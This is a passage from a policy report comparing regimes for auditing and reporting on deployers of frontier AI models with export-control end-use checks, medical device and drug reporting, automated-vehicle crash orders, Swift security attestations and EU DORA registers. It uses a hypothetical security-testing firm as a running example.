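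An American officer has no power to enter a foreign factory. BIS therefore notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit through the embassy and the host government. The notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, and a government that refuses or delays can prevent the visit. An honest buyer in an uncooperative country may then go unverified. When the inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, BIS declined, partly because the number depends on where its officers can get access.

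### What the American checks find

The latest Commerce total comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The report doesn't break the checks down by result, so the table also includes the inspector general's figures for an earlier group of checks. The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, that checks buyers of American weapons and other defence goods. Blue Lantern's latest results are in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

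| Programme | Checks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, all countries, fiscal 2025 | 1,840 in 73 countries: 54 before a licence, 1,786 after shipment | No breakdown |
| Commerce, checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 676 | 80% favourable, 6% unfavourable, 14% unverified |
| State, Blue Lantern, fiscal 2025 | More than 390 begun in 82 countries; more than 350 closed | 27% of closed cases unfavourable |

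The two departments' results aren't directly comparable, because State rates a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable and Commerce rates it as unverified. Refusal was the most common problem in Blue Lantern cases, with 55 cases in fiscal 2025, up from 32 the year before. Commerce's two unsatisfactory ratings add up to about 20%, which is closer to State's figure.

Both departments choose cases that look risky, so neither figure measures how common misuse is, and trends are hard to interpret. More than a third of Blue Lantern cases were unfavourable in fiscal 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Buyers may have behaved better in 2025, but State also began about 100 more checks than the year before and may have included cases that looked less suspicious. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 17% to 50%, but the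 region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks.

Few people do this work. BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023. According to a U.S. House bill, there were also 11 officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025. If there were still 11, each did roughly 150, or three a week. At that pace an officer can see that a machine exists and ask what it makes, but can't do a site visit like the one described for Orrin Vale. For some firearms checks, BIS relied on staff from another Commerce agency, and GAO found that BIS had given them no guidance. Congress has since provided money for more officers, and BIS reports a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026.

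The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks in China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for checks after delivery, about one in 14,600. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk. The objection is fair, since the share of all exports that officers check is a poor measure of how many dangerous ones they check.

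The auditors found that 99 of BIS's 642 checks were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS hadn't put the Chinese companies on its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case software can't send reminders about overdue checks.

The Russia audit found similar gaps. Some unverified buyers went onto the watch list the day BIS closed the case, but one was added 706 days later, and 15 were never added. One Hong Kong company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in the city. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. BIS staff acknowledged to the auditors that they should have nominated companies after 19 of the 94 unverified checks but hadn't.

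Most of these failures happened in the office, after the officer had done the visit. A model developer could avoid them at little expense by having its software open a case for every failed audit, alert a manager when the case is overdue, and limit the customer's access until someone closes it. Measuring whether the checks improve compliance is harder. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to tell how much its checks do so.

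### Approval in advance, and the rule on model weights

Under the Validated End-User programme, BIS approves a trusted buyer once, for particular items at particular sites, and suppliers can then ship those items without a separate licence for each order. In return, the buyer agrees to file reports and allow on-site reviews by American officials.

A newer version covers data centres that want advanced AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Ordinary chip buyers do not have to keep such logs, so an inspector visiting one may know how many chips it has received but not how many should be there now.

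Like the verified access programmes that model developers run, the programme checks customers thoroughly at the start and then lets them work. But Anthropic's guide to its cyber programme mentions no periodic reports. The closest equivalent to a chip inventory would be a half-yearly list of users, keys and connected products, which would have revealed Orrin Vale's fourth key soon after June.

In September 2025 BIS revoked Validated End-User approvals that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive manufacturing equipment without individual licences. The factories now need licences, and BIS controls their capacity and level of technology. BIS describes the change as closing a loophole and doesn't accuse the factories of failing a review. An approved company can therefore lose its status because government policy changes, which weakens its reason to spend money on compliance.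 According to Avellar and Grunewald, the data-centre version of the Validated End-User programme still had its reporting duties in September 2026.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mainly a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. The rule also extended export controls to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS planned to repeal it formally by the end of fiscal 2026.

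The control on weights covered only transfers of the weights, so the government would have learned little from it about most deployers. A software company that pays for access to Claude never receives the weights, so it would not have needed a licence or had to meet licence conditions.

### Britain's open licences

Britain's open general export licence is the closest match in export control to a general release with conditions. The government publishes the licence in advance for specified goods and destinations, and any exporter that can meet the conditions registers online and can usually start at once. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)* lists the main conditions, which include keeping records, reporting on use every year and accepting inspections. The exporter is in much the same position as a deployer, because it has permission to use something sensitive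 and passes the results to customers the government may never deal with.

These licences are popular because they save work. Exporters registered for them 523 times in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a quarterly average of 362 since 2008 (Export Control Joint Unit, *Strategic export controls commentary*, 2026). The government expects a new combined licence for dual-use goods to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year (Squire Patton Boggs, *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, 2026).

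Many of the licences still require a yearly usage return, and the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/02* (2026) announced an updated list of them in January. The form is much shorter than the annual report proposed for Orrin Vale. *Open Licence Returns* (Berry, 2026) describes its five columns: licence number, destination, type of end user, number of uses and period. The only end-user types are government, commercial, private individual and other.

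The government can use these returns to see broad patterns, but not to find a suspicious buyer. *Open licence returns*, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills guidance that applied until January 2026, let an exporter combine shipments to two different companies in the same country on one line. It also required a "nil return" from an exporter that hadn't used its licence, and this rule would be worth copying for deployers.

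The old guidance exempted exports of "technology", meaning information such as blueprints, designs and some software. A model's answers are more like technology in this sense than like machine parts. The exemption has probably narrowed, since the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licence technology for dual-use items* (2013, last updated December 2025) now lists a reporting requirement.

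Officials are also gaining a way to check the returns. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/13* (2026) announced that exporters will have to put their licence reference on the customs declaration for every physical shipment. Officials could then compare the number of shipments declared to customs with the number the exporter reports, much as a developer can compare Orrin Vale's declared requests with its bills. A design sent by email doesn't go through customs, so the exporter's own records may be the only evidence of it.

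Even a very large company can keep those records badly. *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026), from HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, reports that Airbus Operations paid £6.4 million, mainly for failing to keep accurate records of technology transfers under its open licences. The failures lasted for a sustained period before November 2022, and Airbus reported them itself. When a model runs on a developer's or cloud company's servers, software can record each transfer automatically unless someone has switched off the logging.

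### What British inspectors find

The UK government carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024. Inspectors aim to contact an exporter soon after it gets its first licence, then return at intervals that depend on risk. They give each company one of four grades, and if they find it non-compliant, they try to go back within six to eight months.

| Grade | Meaning | First checks (78) | Routine checks (224) | Revisits (60) |
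|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | All documents in order | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Generally compliant | Minor slips, such as typing errors | 22% | 27% | 15% |
| Not fully compliant | Repeated minor errors, or a serious error in one of several shipments | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Non-compliant | Significant errors, such as goods or destinations the licence doesn't allow | 24% | 18% | 8% |

These figures measure whether exporters followed their licences, and most of the faults don't show whether a buyer misused the goods. Inspectors also concentrated on priority sites and intelligence leads, so exporters in general may comply more often.

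About two thirds of exporters had something wrong at their first check, and only slightly fewer did at routine checks. The first audits of AI deployers will probably find errors at most firms too. A developer that suspended every firm with an error would lose many honest customers and teach the rest to hide their mistakes. British officials sent 66 warning letters in 2025 and suspended only two exporters' licences, both for repeated breaches.

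All of the revisited exporters had failed before, and 63% now had everything in order. This suggests that inspection with a follow-up visit works fairly well on careless companies. Part of the improvement may be temporary, since a company that has just failed knows the inspectors are coming back.

Exporters also report themselves to HMRC, which received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, about four times the number of non-compliant grades that inspectors gave. HMRC answered most disclosures with warning letters and offered only four financial settlements. Developers could likewise promise lighter treatment to a deployer that reports its own mistake before anyone asks. The promise should not cover deliberate misuse, because a violator could then avoid the penalty by confessing just before an audit.

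### Yearly declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines yearly declarations with inspections of civilian industry. Chemical companies tell their government about listed chemicals they make or use above set amounts. The government passes these declarations to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks them by inspecting some of the plants. Stricter rules apply to the more dangerous chemicals.

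Countries that join the treaty agree to inspections in advance, which largely solves the problem of host-government consent. An AI treaty could copy this, but the thresholds would be much harder to copy, because an army needs chemical weapons in large quantities, while a serious break-in might take only about a hundred requests to a model.

### How model access differs from a machine

An export control officer can find a machine tool, check its serial number and see what it is making. If the buyer refuses the visit, the Commerce Department can investigate or block the next sale, but it can't switch off a machine that is already in the factory.

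Model access is easier to control than exported goods because it is a continuing service. The developer or the cloud company can log every request and stop the service the same day. Neither needs officers in 73 countries or a foreign government's permission to examine logs on its own servers.

The lack of a physical object also makes monitoring harder. A developer can see which account sent a request, but not how many people use that account. The model's output can leave the customer's premises in seconds, and attack code keeps working after the developer closes the account. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item. When anyone can call a model at any time, it isn't obvious whether the export is the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself.

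The 2026 proposals for AI chips show how much export control depends on having a physical object to find. Avellar and Grunewald rate two new ways of checking location highly. In one, servers at known places send a signal to a chip and time its reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. In the other, the seller demands certain chips back at short notice, which a buyer that has smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to do. Neither method has a useful equivalent for a paid model account.

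The end-use declaration is the proposal that transfers most easily, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. The chip buyer states what it will compute, and the seller checks the statement against company records and other public evidence of the buyer's business. For example, a furniture importer that orders thousands of chips for drug discovery would have to explain why it needs them. Cloud companies could question their customers in the same way if export law came to cover remote access, an issue the June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable left unsettled.

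The comparison with a firm's line of business is particularly weak for dual-use work. Orrin Vale declares that it attacks computer systems with permission, and public records confirm that this is its business. The firm would pass the check whether the fourth key was running legitimate overnight tests or was being used by a thief. The check is better at catching shell companies and customers with no plausible need for the model.

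A model developer can make more use of a buyer's declaration than a chip seller can, because it can keep checking the declaration against how the buyer uses the model. If Orrin Vale declares tests for banks and hospitals, the developer can use software to look for requests about power stations. A chip seller cannot see what its chips compute and would need records from whoever runs them. The developer loses much of this advantage if it agrees not to keep any text from the buyer's use of the model.

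Under American export law, an exporter that notices warning signs in a sale must ask about them, and it can't protect itself by avoiding the information. A similar rule for AI would help. A developer that received repeated alerts about an account would have to question the customer, even if it had not kept the text that triggered them. The rule could still allow zero data retention, which customers have good reasons to want.

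## Product safety: reports from hospitals, manufacturers and pharmacies

Regulators of medical devices, drugs and cars usually want to know whether a product hurts people in ordinary use. Collecting information about such harm after a product goes on sale is called post-market surveillance. These regulators usually assume that the buyer means well, whereas export authorities mainly want to know whether the buyer is misusing the product.

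Some harms are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an implant seriously injures one patient in 5,000. A trial with 500 patients has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9998^500) of including at least one injury. If surgeons later fit the implant in 200,000 people, about 40 will be hurt. Trials also enrol carefully selected patients under controlled conditions, as *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* points out, so they can miss problems that affect other patients.

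These late discoveries are common. Of the high-risk therapeutic devices that US regulators approved over a decade, more than a third later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The recalled devices had no consistent features that would have identified them in advance. Stein and Dunlop make a similar case for monitoring AI models, which may perform differently once connected to a web browser or another AI system.

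### What hospitals must report

A hospital is in much the same position as an AI deployer. It uses a device that another company made, and it knows the patient and often sees the result. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of drugs and devices, sets out three duties:

- If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital tells both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of learning of it.
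- If a device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital has the same deadline but tells only the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device.
- By 1 January, the hospital sends the FDA a summary of the past year's reports.

The hospital doesn't have to prove that the device was at fault. It must report once it has information that reasonably suggests a connection.

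The FDA can use the yearly summary to check for missing incident reports, including ones that a manufacturer never passed on. But a hospital with no reportable events doesn't have to file, according to the FDA's *Instructions for Completing the Medical Device Reporting Annual User Facility Report*. So when a hospital files nothing, the FDA can't tell whether it had no reportable events or ignored the rules. Britain's "nil return" for unused export licences avoids this problem.

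### The inspections of 17 hospitals

In December 2015, after scandals over two devices, the FDA began checking whether hospitals met these duties. Power morcellators, which cut up growths in the uterus so that surgeons can remove them through small openings, could spread undetected cancer. Duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat, could carry infections between patients. Contaminated scopes infected or exposed as many as 350 patients at 41 medical centres worldwide between 2010 and 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016).

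The FDA inspected 17 hospitals after learning of possible harm there from these devices and finding no matching reports. Ong (2016), in *FDA*, published the agency's written answers about the results. Inspectors cited 15 of the hospitals for problems such as missing procedures and late or unsent reports. Six of the 17 belonged to an FDA partnership in which hospitals agree to report device problems.

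The FDA chose hospitals that it already suspected, so the result doesn't mean that 88% of all American hospitals break the rules. But Jeffrey Shuren, the FDA's head of devices, thought the problem was much wider. *FDA announces effort to 'modernize' device malfunction and injury reporting* (Dworetzky, 2016) quotes him as saying there was "limited to no reporting" at some hospitals. *FDA zeroes in on hospitals that underreport medical device-related injuries, deaths* (Sanborn) notes that the FDA hadn't previously enforced the duty to report at every hospital.

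The FDA didn't punish the hospitals it had caught. It told Ong that some had responded inadequately to significant violations, but that they were willing to cooperate and it saw no need for further action. It also said that staff may not realise a device contributed to a death, especially if the patient dies months or years later. That explains some missing reports, but not why a hospital would fail to write a reporting procedure.

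Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action. An AI developer could set these actions in advance. For example, it could require a deployer that missed a report to file monthly reports until an auditor confirms that its procedures work.

The inspections also show how to find missing reports. Other organisations had received information about the hospitals' events, and the FDA compared it with its own files. A developer could similarly check deployers' reports against its alerts, complaints from clients and public notices of data breaches.

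### What has changed since 2016

After the inspections, the FDA asked hospitals whether it should change or abolish their reporting duties. Shuren suggested that software could instead search patient records for device identification numbers and detect patterns, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA's list of requirements still includes all three duties.

For decades the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of a separate report on each incident, which hid severe injuries from the public. It announced the end of that programme in 2019, but research in The BMJ found that it had continued to allow summary reports through unpublished exemptions (described in Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*).

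Many of the summaries were nearly useless. In 57% of them, the company identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, and these errors left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. An AI deployer's annual report could hide serious cases in the same way if it replaced individual incident reports.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single public database for reports on all the products it regulates, to replace seven older systems that together received about six million reports a year. The agency planned to move device reports to the new database by the end of May and to publish them in real time. The database should make patterns easier to find, but it will still lack any details that companies leave out of their reports.

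### Drugs that only certified pharmacies can dispense

The FDA requires the manufacturers of some dangerous drugs to supervise the people who prescribe and dispense them. It does this through risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS), which Congress authorised in 2007. REMS are probably the closest precedent for a rule requiring AI developers to audit their deployers.

In the strictest programmes, doctors must complete training and enrol before they can prescribe the drug. Pharmacies must be certified and check that each prescription meets the conditions, and wholesalers supply only certified pharmacies. The manufacturer audits participants, corrects or removes those that break the rules, and sends the FDA regular assessments. The law requires assessments by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, though the FDA can ask for them more often.

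One programme covers fast-acting fentanyl medicines, powerful opioids that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. They are meant only for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance, because the same dose can kill someone without that tolerance. From 2012 the manufacturers ran the programme jointly and enrolled prescribers, pharmacies and patients.

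In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Rollman and colleagues examined thousands of pages of the programme's records, obtained under freedom of information law. Surveys in the assessments suggested that most doctors and pharmacists knew the main rules, but insurance claims suggested that between 35% and 55% of patients who received the drugs weren't opioid-tolerant. The true share may be lower, because claims can miss drugs that a patient paid for in cash, but even half of 35% would be alarming.

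The manufacturers and the FDA had evidence of widespread unsafe prescribing from the programme's assessments, yet the basic controls changed little for years. In December 2020 the FDA required prescribers to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies to verify it before dispensing. It also required a patient registry to track serious harm such as overdoses.

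The revised programme checks each use, whereas the original relied too much on what people knew and had signed. An AI developer could make a similar change for security testing by requiring the customer to attach a permission reference to each job before it loosens the model's cyber safeguards. The reference could still be false, but an auditor would have something specific to check.

The regulator also has to act on the assessments. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 49 REMS and found that nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had requested. The FDA had judged that only seven of the 49 programmes met all their goals. If a law required developers to audit their customers, the regulator would need enough staff to read the audits and the power to reject incomplete ones.

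### Crashes of automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects reports much faster. Under an order first issued in 2021, named companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a human must watch the road.

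The order named 106 manufacturers, software developers and operators in May 2026. A company that runs robotaxis built by someone else is a deployer in the ordinary sense and may have to report directly, but private car owners don't have to report.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused serious enough damage or injury. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts any information about a crash as notice, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. A late or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

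The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June that year, relaxed several requirements.

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days; updates the next month if there is new information |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
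| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, with most minor crashes caused by another vehicle left out |
| No crashes that month | A report confirming this | Nothing |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days, and companies usually called about the worst crashes anyway. A one-day deadline makes more sense for AI misuse if the developer can suspend an account as soon as it reads the report.

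The case for dropping the monthly nil report is weaker. Dropping it saved companies some work but left NHTSA unsure whether companies that file nothing have anything to report. The FDA has the same problem with hospitals. NHTSA partly makes up for this by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. An AI regulator would have fewer such sources, so it should require a nil report at least once a year.

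NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names. Companies can ask it to withhold only three kinds of business information: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The last exception is significant because the written account can be the most useful part of a report. The files listed on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page run to 15 May 2026.

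Later that month, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged and planned to write it into permanent regulations. Otherwise the order will expire in April 2028. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours to prepare. It rejected a proposal for independent verification, partly because verification would delay reports while the evidence was fresh, and declined to require reports of near-misses.

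Crash reports leave out other kinds of harm. *Green Lights And Red Flags* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. If a car delayed an ambulance without hitting anything, its operator wouldn't have to report the delay under the crash-reporting order. An AI reporting rule limited to deaths and large financial losses would similarly miss an attack that someone stopped just in time.

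### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over two million. The second company reported fewer crashes, but it had ten per million miles, while the first had two.

NHTSA's published data can't support this calculation, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In May 2026 the agency refused to add mileage to the reporting requirements. It uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for NHTSA, since a single crash can reveal a defect, but readers of a public list of named companies will probably compare them. VDOT, Virginia's transport department, pointed out that California requires operators to submit both incident reports and miles travelled.

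Medical device data has the same gap. The FDA's device database doesn't record how many procedures doctors performed, so *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* warns against using its reports to compare the risks of different heart catheters.

For AI, the closest equivalent to miles driven is the number of tasks completed, counted separately for each kind of work. For a security firm, a task would be an authorised test. Requests are easier to count but much less useful. Orrin Vale Testing made one out-of-range scan in 118 tests, or about 0.8%. The same mistake looks 10,000 times rarer when measured against the 1.18 million requests the firm declared. A firm could also lower its error rate per request just by switching to an agent that sends more requests.

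A developer should still collect both numbers, since it can check the number of requests against its own records. For agents that act without approval, the number of actions may be a better measure than either.

Adjusting for mileage wouldn't correct for differences in how well companies detect crashes. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that depends on owners to call. AI deployers also differ in how well they detect incidents, so a developer should read a firm's incident rate alongside its number of internal reviews.

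Rates are also less useful for rare, severe misuse, because one attempt to design a biological weapon would matter just as much at a company that completed ten million harmless tasks as at one that completed only a few.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Product safety reporting depends on the deployer seeing the harm and someone tracing it to the product. The hospital inspections show that even honest deployers don't always see it. An infection from a dirty scope, for example, may appear after the patient has gone home. A fault in an AI-based device can be even harder to see if it makes the device slightly less accurate for one group of patients, because no single case looks unusual. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the FDA's reporting system captures problems with AI-based devices. The agency had authorised 950 of these devices by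 August 2024.

Regulators can make the second premise easier to meet. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, a company has to determine only whether its software was on, not whether it caused the crash. A rule for AI could require a security firm to report any outage that occurs at a client's site within, say, a day of a test in which the firm used the model. Some of the reported outages would be unrelated to the test, but the firm couldn't avoid reporting an outage by blaming something else.

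Both premises hold fairly well for Orrin Vale's out-of-range scan. The tester saw the mistake, the firm knew which tool he had used, and nobody wanted it to happen.

Deliberate misuse is different because the deployer may profit from the harm. If Orrin Vale's founders were secretly selling access through the fourth key, they would understand the harm better than anyone and have a strong reason not to report it. A hospital may hide an injury out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, but it doesn't normally profit from the injury.

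An honest deployer may not know about the harm either. A criminal could use the code checker from the earlier example to find a flaw, then attack a hospital in another country. The software company would see an ordinary request about code, and the hospital probably couldn't link the attack to a model, so neither could file a useful report.

A regulator could connect the two by collecting information from victims. The hospital would supply the times of the attack, the addresses involved and any code it recovered, and developers and cloud companies would search their records for a match. The FDA found the hospitals' missing reports in a similar way, but this method would work only if the hospital discovered the break-in before developers and cloud companies deleted their records.

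## Financial regulation: attestations, registers and independent tests

Financial regulation deals with deliberate misuse more directly than product safety regulation does, because some people open bank accounts to commit crimes. Three arrangements are relevant to AI. Swift, a network that carries payment instructions between banks, requires its members to attest to their security every year. EU law requires banks to list their technology suppliers and secure the right to audit them. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to check their customers and report suspicious activity, even when the customer is another bank whose own clients they can't see.

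### Swift's yearly attestation

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank. They used its Swift connection to send forged payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves. They tried to take almost $1 billion and moved $81 million to the Philippines. The weak point was the member bank's own computers, which Swift didn't run, just as a model developer doesn't run its deployers' systems.

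Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme, which is compulsory for all members. The yearly cycle has four steps.

1. Swift updates its list of security controls. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and six advisory controls, according to Deloitte.
2. An independent assessor reviews the member's controls. As Swift's *Customer Security Programme* explains, this can be an outside firm or the member's own risk, compliance or internal audit staff.
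3. Between July and December, the member states whether it meets each control. If it doesn't meet one, it gives a date for fixing the problem.
4. Other members can read the attestation if the member grants them access.

Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* lists five grounds for reporting a member to its financial supervisor: having no valid attestation, missing a mandatory control, skipping the independent assessment, connecting through a non-compliant service provider, and failing to complete an external assessment that Swift specifically demanded. Supervisors can see these failures in real time.

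Two of the grounds would be especially useful for AI. One lets Swift demand an external assessment when it doubts a member's own staff. The other, the rule on service providers, would make a deployer partly responsible for choosing a trustworthy reseller or log host.

Sharing attestations with other members gives a bank a commercial reason to comply, because its partners may limit their business with it if its security is poor. Orrin Vale Testing's clients could similarly ask for its attestation before letting it attack their systems.

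Swift also changes its controls as its members' technology changes. It made protection of outsourced critical work mandatory in the 2024 version because more members were using cloud services, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). For 2026 it revised the control on data moving through members' back offices, as BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* describes. An AI developer would probably need to revise its list of controls more than once a year.

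### What Swift's attestation rates show

Swift reported that 89% of its customers met the first deadline, at the end of 2017. The later figures come from Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022), the National Bank of Belgium, and Swift's *Annual review 2024*.

| Year | Customers with a valid attestation | Share with an independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not yet required |
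| 2021 | 89% | Over 94% |
| 2023 | 86% | 93% |
| 2024 | 94% | 91% |

Swift's review doesn't define the group that the 94% is based on, so the jump in 2024 may reflect a real improvement or a change in how Swift counts.

Swift emphasises that members with attestations send over 99% of its traffic. That is reassuring about most payments, but it is a poor measure of theft risk because a thief needs only one badly protected member. In 2023, 14% of Swift's roughly 11,800 users, or about 1,650 institutions, had no valid attestation.

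The members' answers also look optimistic. In 2023, 84% declared that they met every mandatory control. If that is a share of all customers, like the 86% with a valid attestation, only about 2% of customers attested and admitted missing a control. British export inspectors find something wrong at about two thirds of companies on a first visit. The two sets of rules are very different, but banks are unlikely to be that much better at following theirs.

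Weak assessments could explain part of the gap. Members choose their own assessors, and about half of those with an independent assessment in 2023 used internal staff. Swift has described the assessment as cheaper and quicker than an audit, and in 2022 it let some members reuse the previous year's assessment. The National Bank of Belgium reports that assessors' work varied in quality, which was one reason Swift began certifying assessors in 2023. Certification can improve assessors' skills, but those whom members choose and pay still have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had.

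According to the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report, nobody had reported a fraudulent customer message on the network since the start of 2021. This is the best evidence for the programme, but it came from Swift and depends on members reporting their own break-ins. Swift had also introduced tools that detect and block suspicious payments, so the result can't be attributed to the attestations alone. Still, three years without a reported case is a good result for a network that thieves had used to steal $81 million.

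Supervisors have made less use of the attestations than the central banks that oversee Swift expected. One difficulty is that several authorities may share responsibility for banks in one country, so Swift has to work out who should see what. An AI developer could ask the intended readers beforehand which fields they would use, to avoid collecting information nobody reads.

No law required Swift to build all this. The central banks relied on persuasion until a 2025 Belgian law gave the country's central bank enforceable powers over Swift, as Vincent Versluys, a risk analyst at that bank, explains in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*. Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise require a yearly attestation by contract. But Swift can report a bank to a supervisor that already has power over it, whereas a developer that found a bad attestation from Orrin Vale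 would have no AI supervisor to report it to.

### The EU's registers of technology contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It is meant to keep them running when their technology fails. Each firm must maintain a register of its contracts for technology services, and supervisors collect the registers every year.

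In a 2024 trial, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate financial supervision across the EU, ran almost 1,000 registers through 116 data-quality checks. Only 6.5% passed every check, though half of the others failed fewer than five. Even a small error can matter, because if two banks enter different identification numbers for the same supplier, a supervisor may not notice that both depend on it.

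The registers were good enough to use a year later. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the authorities used them to find suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The authorities then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical work, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also includes data centre and network operators and makers of financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

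No specialist AI developer is on the list. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future. He said they were interested in joining but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

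Designation would give EU officials powers over Anthropic or OpenAI. The lead overseer, the authority responsible for a critical supplier, can demand information, investigate, inspect, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). These powers may be weaker in practice. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, although the list of critical suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries.

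The overseer would mainly check whether the developer's service is secure and reliable. It might find that a failure at Anthropic would stop work at 200 banks, but it wouldn't normally look for a customer using Claude to attack hospitals.

### If the supplier audited the user

Under DORA, a bank must include certain terms in its technology contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists rights to audit and inspect the supplier, and terms on incidents, subcontractors and cooperation with regulators. Contracts for critical services have stricter terms, such as requiring the supplier to take part in realistic test attacks. In July 2026 the European authorities issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. It puts no new legal duties on developers, but their bank customers will probably ask them harder questions.

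Banks haven't always secured these rights. In July 2024, six months before the law applied, the National Bank of Belgium surveyed 132 financial firms. Noemi de Guzman reports, in the same article as Versluys, that the main gaps included inadequate audit clauses and poor knowledge of subcontractors.

The user audits the supplier here because the user suffers if the supplier fails. Monitoring misuse requires the supplier to audit the user, because the user might do harm with the supplier's model. Reversing the audit right would change several things.

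A bank may have a few dozen important technology suppliers and can examine each in turn. A developer can have many thousands of business customers, so it would have to audit a sample of them.

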